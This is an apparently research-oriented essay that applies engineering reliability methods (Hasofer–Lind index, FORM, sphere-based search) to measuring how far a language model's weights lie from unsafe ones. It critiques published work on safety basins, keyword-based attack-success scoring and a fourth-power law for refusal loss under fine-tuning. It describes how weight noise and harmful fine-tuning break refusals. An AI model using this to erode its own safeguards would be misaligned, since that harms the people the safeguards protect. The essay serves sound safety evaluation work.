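At a low temperature, the boundary is nearly in the right place, but there is almost no slope to follow. Raising the temperature provides a usable slope but moves the boundary 1.4 standard deviations closer. The closer boundary is the right one for a user who runs the model at a temperature of 1, because the model would comply with a fifth of the requests at that point. A model's reliability index therefore depends on both its weights and how people generate text with it.

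In this example, z is the best substitute for ASR. The Hasofer–Lind index is the same for all limit-state functions that are positive for exactly the same models, so a developer can replace ASR with z and search in one step. With 80 different requests and a limit of 16 failures, the equivalent function is the 16th smallest z.

A reply rarely depends on one word. A model can begin helpfully and then decline, or refuse with a phrase that the developer did not list. The noisy copies of Qwen refused in new words, which shows how a substitute based on reference refusals, such as Entesari and Fazlyab's differentiable constraint, can put the boundary too close.

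Interpolating between measured scores is even riskier. In one of Vořechovský's examples, a shallow two-bar truss, 10 meters across, carries a load on its top joint. The joint settles about one meter above the supports or, if the truss snaps through, about one meter below them. The load and the initial bend in one bar are random. The true failure probability is about 1 in 39,000, but when he fitted a smooth surface to the joint's final height, he got an estimate of about 0.8. A smooth surface fitted across a two-meter jump can swing wildly on either side of it, and here safe combinations of load and bend were misclassified as failures. On two test functions without a jump, the same kind of interpolation improved his estimates.

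### Searching with only "safe" and "failed"

Vořechovský's own method ignores the size of the output and uses only its label:

1. Rescale the inputs to independent standard normal variables and surround the origin with nested spheres. The first sphere leaves 10% of the probability outside it, the second 1%, the third 0.1%, and so on.
2. Spread points over the spheres and test them, generally from the inside outward, until one fails.
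3. After the first failure, also consider points whose two nearest tested neighbors have different labels, because the boundary probably passes near them.
4. Test the point that would settle the label of the largest share of the remaining probability, and repeat.
5. To estimate the failure probability, give every untested point the label of its nearest tested neighbor.

For the truss, this took about 100 simulations. Standard importance sampling, which concentrates its samples where failures are likely, needed 5,000 for the same accuracy, and subset simulation needed more than 10,000.

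The method becomes much more expensive as the number of variables N grows. Sphere number i gets

N × ln(N × 10ⁱ)

points. With ten variables, this is 46 points on the first sphere and 161 on the sixth. In a test with ten variables, a flat boundary and a failure probability of one in a million, the search needed about 500 evaluations to find its first failure. With seven billion weights, the first sphere alone would require about 175 billion altered models, each answering the whole list of harmful requests. The spheres would also have almost the same radius, for the geometric reasons that make Gaussian noise nearly constant in length, so searching outward would accomplish little.

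A developer could instead search only the space spanned by 50 observed fine-tuning updates. The first three spheres would then require just under 1,300 altered models, which is feasible. But this search can't find failures outside those 50 directions, and Vořechovský tested at most ten variables, where his estimates were already rather rough.

The method can also overlook small, isolated failure regions. On a test function with twenty of them and one large outer region, it estimated a failure probability of 0.034, when the true value was 0.073. It labeled a small region safe if the tested points around it were safe. Nobody has established whether unsafe weight settings form isolated regions like these.

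### Many requests, many design points

Engineers call the steel truss with 13 bars a series system because it fails when any one part fails. A language model is also a series system if the developer counts compliance with any harmful request as failure. Each request can then have its own design point.

Vořechovský uses a common benchmark with four ways to fail, two with design points at a distance of 3 and two at 3.5. FORM applied to one of the nearest points gives a failure probability of 1 in 740, but the true probability is 1 in 450. Adding the FORM probabilities of all four gives 1 in 316, which is too high, mainly because the two nearer boundaries bend away from the origin. Those two boundaries also tie for the lowest margin at the origin, so the slope of the margin is undefined where the search for a design point would normally start.

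FORM's error can be much larger if the search finds the wrong point. Another benchmark has design points at distances of 4.26, 5.13, 5.26 and 5.90. The margin rises over a high peak on the way to the nearest one, so a search that follows the slope downhill ends at the point at distance 5.26 instead. FORM then estimates a failure probability about 150 times too low and attributes nearly all of the risk to the wrong variable.

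A language model's margin can also rise near its starting weights. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from Vicuna-7B-v1.3, some slightly altered copies resisted harmful requests better than the original. A search that follows the slope toward lower margins from the original weights could therefore move away from a nearby failure on the other side of the rise.

The number of failures the developer allows also matters. Suppose each of 80 requests has a flat boundary 4 standard deviations away. At one extreme, all the boundaries face the same way, so all the requests fail together. At the other, the boundaries are at right angles to each other, so random failures are independent.

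| When the model counts as failed | Index | Same direction | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 failed request | Hasofer–Lind | 4 | 4 |
| | Generalized | 4 | 2.8 |
| At 16 failed requests | Hasofer–Lind | 4 | 16 |
| | Generalized | 4 | 15.8 |

If the boundaries are at right angles, an update has to cross 16 of them to reach the looser limit, at a distance of 4 × √16 = 16. The 16 requests can be chosen in about 27 quadrillion ways, each with its own design point, which is too many to list. The stricter limit has only 80 design points, but FORM based on one of them gives a failure probability 80 times too low.

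The cliffs in published ASR curves are weak evidence that most requests share a direction. Random noise disturbs every direction at once, so requests that depend on different weights could still fail at about the same noise level.

A better approach is to search for each request's design point separately. Eighty searches that each use one request take about as much computation as one search that uses all eighty at every step. The developer can then treat the boundaries as flat, rescale by the load model, and calculate the angle between each pair. The cosine of that angle is the correlation between the two margins. The developer can use these correlations to draw millions of random sets of 80 margins and count how often 16 or more are negative, without running the language model again.

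This calculation includes FORM's errors for each request, and a single request may have several design points. It also covers only the requests on the list. If failing on any one request counts as failure, adding requests can lower the Hasofer–Lind index but never raise it, so a developer could report a better index by testing fewer requests. Models are therefore comparable only if their developers use the same list.

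### Unsafe or just broken?

Peng and colleagues found that altered models could still write fluently after they had stopped refusing, while Chen and colleagues concluded that models outside the basin lose all their capabilities. The replies that Peng and colleagues printed for LLaMA2 show how both outcomes can occur on the same line. The last column shows how a search for refusal phrases would classify each reply.

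| α | Arithmetic question | Request for a guide to computer viruses | Keyword verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Unrelated words | Unrelated words | Attack succeeded |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Starts a guide | Attack succeeded |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refuses | Attack failed |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses | Attack failed |
| 0.5 | Unrelated words | Unrelated words | Attack succeeded |

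The model stopped refusing at −0.25 and lost its arithmetic at 0.25, a change of the same size in the opposite direction. Even so, the guide it wrote at −0.25 would not help anyone write a virus, since its first step is to identify the needs of the person the reader wants to help.

A keyword search can count useless answers and gibberish as successful attacks, and it can also count responses as refusals when the model hasn't refused. When Peng and colleagues gave LLaMA2's chat template to the base model, which has had no safety training, the model sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the search counted the repeated text as a refusal.

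Chen and colleagues' plots can also exaggerate a collapse, because they rescale each score so that its lowest value on the line appears as a total loss. Qwen's coding score did reach zero, but other scores may not have. The noisy copies that refused the hacking request still wrote fluent English at a noise level of 0.01, although the coding score had reached zero at 0.006. If the two noise scales are comparable, the model had lost its coding ability but kept its language and its refusals.

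Llama and Qwen have equally wide basins for safety and general knowledge, as we would expect if the safety test looked for refusals and the models had stopped writing sensible text. That doesn't explain Mistral's narrower safety basin. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in three image-processing models, which could still read text in pictures after their safety had begun to fail. The two groups' results are compatible if there is a band of capable but unsafe models between the basin and the point where they write gibberish, and if the band's width depends on the model and the direction.

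A developer should therefore label altered models as safe, dangerous or broken and measure the distance to the nearest dangerous one. Vořechovský's method accepts more than two labels, but a gradient search has more trouble because a dangerous model must be both unsafe and still capable. For example, his "black swan" function fails only when one variable exceeds 2 and another exceeds 5. The nearest failure is at (2, 5), but the standard search, started from the origin, alternates forever between (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are both safe.

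One way around this is to start from a model that harmful fine-tuning has already made dangerous, then move back toward the original weights while both conditions hold. This gives an upper limit on the distance, since a nearer dangerous model may exist elsewhere. The measured distance also depends on how much ability a model can lose before it counts as broken. Hossain and colleagues set the limit at a loss of a tenth of the model's score on a general test, but a model that has lost more than that could still write persuasive scams.

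### Fine-tuning that curves toward sensitive directions

The failure boundary stays in the same place during fine-tuning because the safety score depends only on the current weights. But the direction of training can change, and so can the directions in weight space to which the safety score is most sensitive. Springer and colleagues describe a curving of the training path that comes from the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

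Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives there, and t the training time, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then early on

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The first term is a straight line and the second bends it. If g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term does not affect safety, but Hg may still have a component in those directions. If it does, movement in those directions grows as t², and the safety loss, which depends on the square of this movement, grows as t⁴.

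Under a fourth-power law, a run that is halfway to failure has caused only a sixteenth of the tolerated rise in safety loss. A developer who checked the model at that point would see little damage. Springer and colleagues think this explains why refusals can seem to collapse suddenly.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The starting model minimizes the safety loss, or at least the loss rises as fast as the Fisher matrix F predicts, apart from third-order terms.
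- A few directions have a curvature of at least λ, and the rest have almost none.
- The fine-tuning gradient starts out almost at a right angle to those sensitive directions.
- The bend is strong enough, which means that ‖F^½ P H g‖ is at least γ, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions.
- Training follows the exact gradient continuously. Real training takes finite steps on small batches of examples, usually with an optimizer that rescales each weight's step.

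The resulting damage, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only if these conditions hold. Their experiments tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether updates overlap with those directions, but did not test whether the safety loss grows as t⁴.

### Problems in the fourth-power proof

The formal statement of the law includes the curvature twice. The definition of γ already contains F^½, so the bound on the safety loss should be proportional to γ²t⁴. The corollary gives λγ²t⁴, although its proof ends with γ²t⁴. The extra λ would be correct if γ measured only the distance moved, as it does in the paper's informal summary.

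For example, suppose one sensitive direction has a curvature λ of 100, and training accelerates into it at 0.1. The distance moved is 0.05t², so the safety loss is ½ × 100 × (0.05t²)², or 0.125t⁴. Under the formal definition, γ is √100 × 0.1 = 1, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the same 0.125t⁴. Multiplying by λ again would give 12.5t⁴, which is 100 times too large. This mistake changes the predicted size of the safety loss but not the power of t.

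The error term is a more serious problem, because it means the proof as written does not establish the law. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in insensitive directions, by a distance proportional to t, and the error in approximating the safety loss can be proportional to the cube of that distance. The proof therefore subtracts a term that can grow as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative at the early times the law is supposed to describe.

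A different argument recovers fourth-power growth in the ideal case where Fg is exactly zero. Training then changes the probability of every safe reply in proportion to t² at first. For small changes, the safety loss is half the average squared relative change in those probabilities, so it grows as t⁴ unless the t² changes cancel. If Fg is small but not zero, the loss grows as t² at first, and t⁴ growth can dominate only later.

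Springer and colleagues also extend the proof to sensitive directions that rotate during training. Their correction for rotation, ρt², grows at the same rate as the ½γt² movement that drives the law, although they describe the effect as minor. The result therefore requires γ to be more than 2ρ, not just more than ρ, as they state. Changes in sensitivity may be large in practice, since Guo and colleagues saw one layer's largest safety eigenvalue grow elevenfold during fine-tuning.

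### Why the path matters

Even with these gaps in the proof, the first update can be a poor guide to where training ends. If the same sensitive direction has a curvature of 100 and the tolerated rise in safety loss is 0.5, the failure boundary is 0.1 away along that direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights at a speed of 1 in a harmless direction and 0.01 in the sensitive one. If it continues in a straight line, the model fails at t = 10, after moving a distance of about 10. If it also accelerates into the sensitive direction at 0.1, the model fails at t = 1.3, after moving about 1.3.

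Both runs start from the same weights and first move in the same direction, so any measure based only on the starting model and the first gradient is identical for both. Distance alone doesn't distinguish them either, because at a distance of 5 one model is still safe and the other failed much earlier in training. The Hasofer–Lind index still gives the correct distance to the nearest unsafe weights, but predicting fine-tuning tolerance also requires knowing which path training takes.

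A developer could estimate the bend before training, although Springer and colleagues say this takes too much computation. Computing the full matrix H would, but the law needs only the product Hg. The developer can approximate Hg by computing the fine-tuning gradient at the starting weights and again after moving the weights by εg, where ε is tiny, then dividing the difference by ε. The average squared dot product of Hg with the gradients of safe replies then estimates γ². This would test the theory with little computation, but it describes only the start of the path, and rounding errors could hide a small bend.

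Fine-tuning a model while recording its safety loss would test the law more directly. On a log-log plot, the slope should be about 2 if the first update already moves into sensitive directions and about 4 if the bend causes most of the damage.

Curvature also threatens some defenses less than Springer and colleagues suggest. They argue that removing the sensitive part of an update protects a model only temporarily. But if a defense removes that part from every update, the weights never move in the original sensitive directions, however strongly the fine-tuning loss curves. The defense can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate, so it would have to recalculate them during training, which takes more computation.

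The most complete remedy is to treat a whole fine-tuning run as the thing that succeeds or fails. The random inputs would be the learning rate, the length of training, the number of examples and the share of them that are harmful. These four variables are few enough for Vořechovský's method, whose first three spheres would take 70 runs. Each run follows its actual path, so the developer needs neither a smooth score nor a Fisher matrix. However, the method requires one label per point, and two runs with the same settings can end differently because of the random order of the examples. The result would also apply only to the kinds of data that the developer chose to test.
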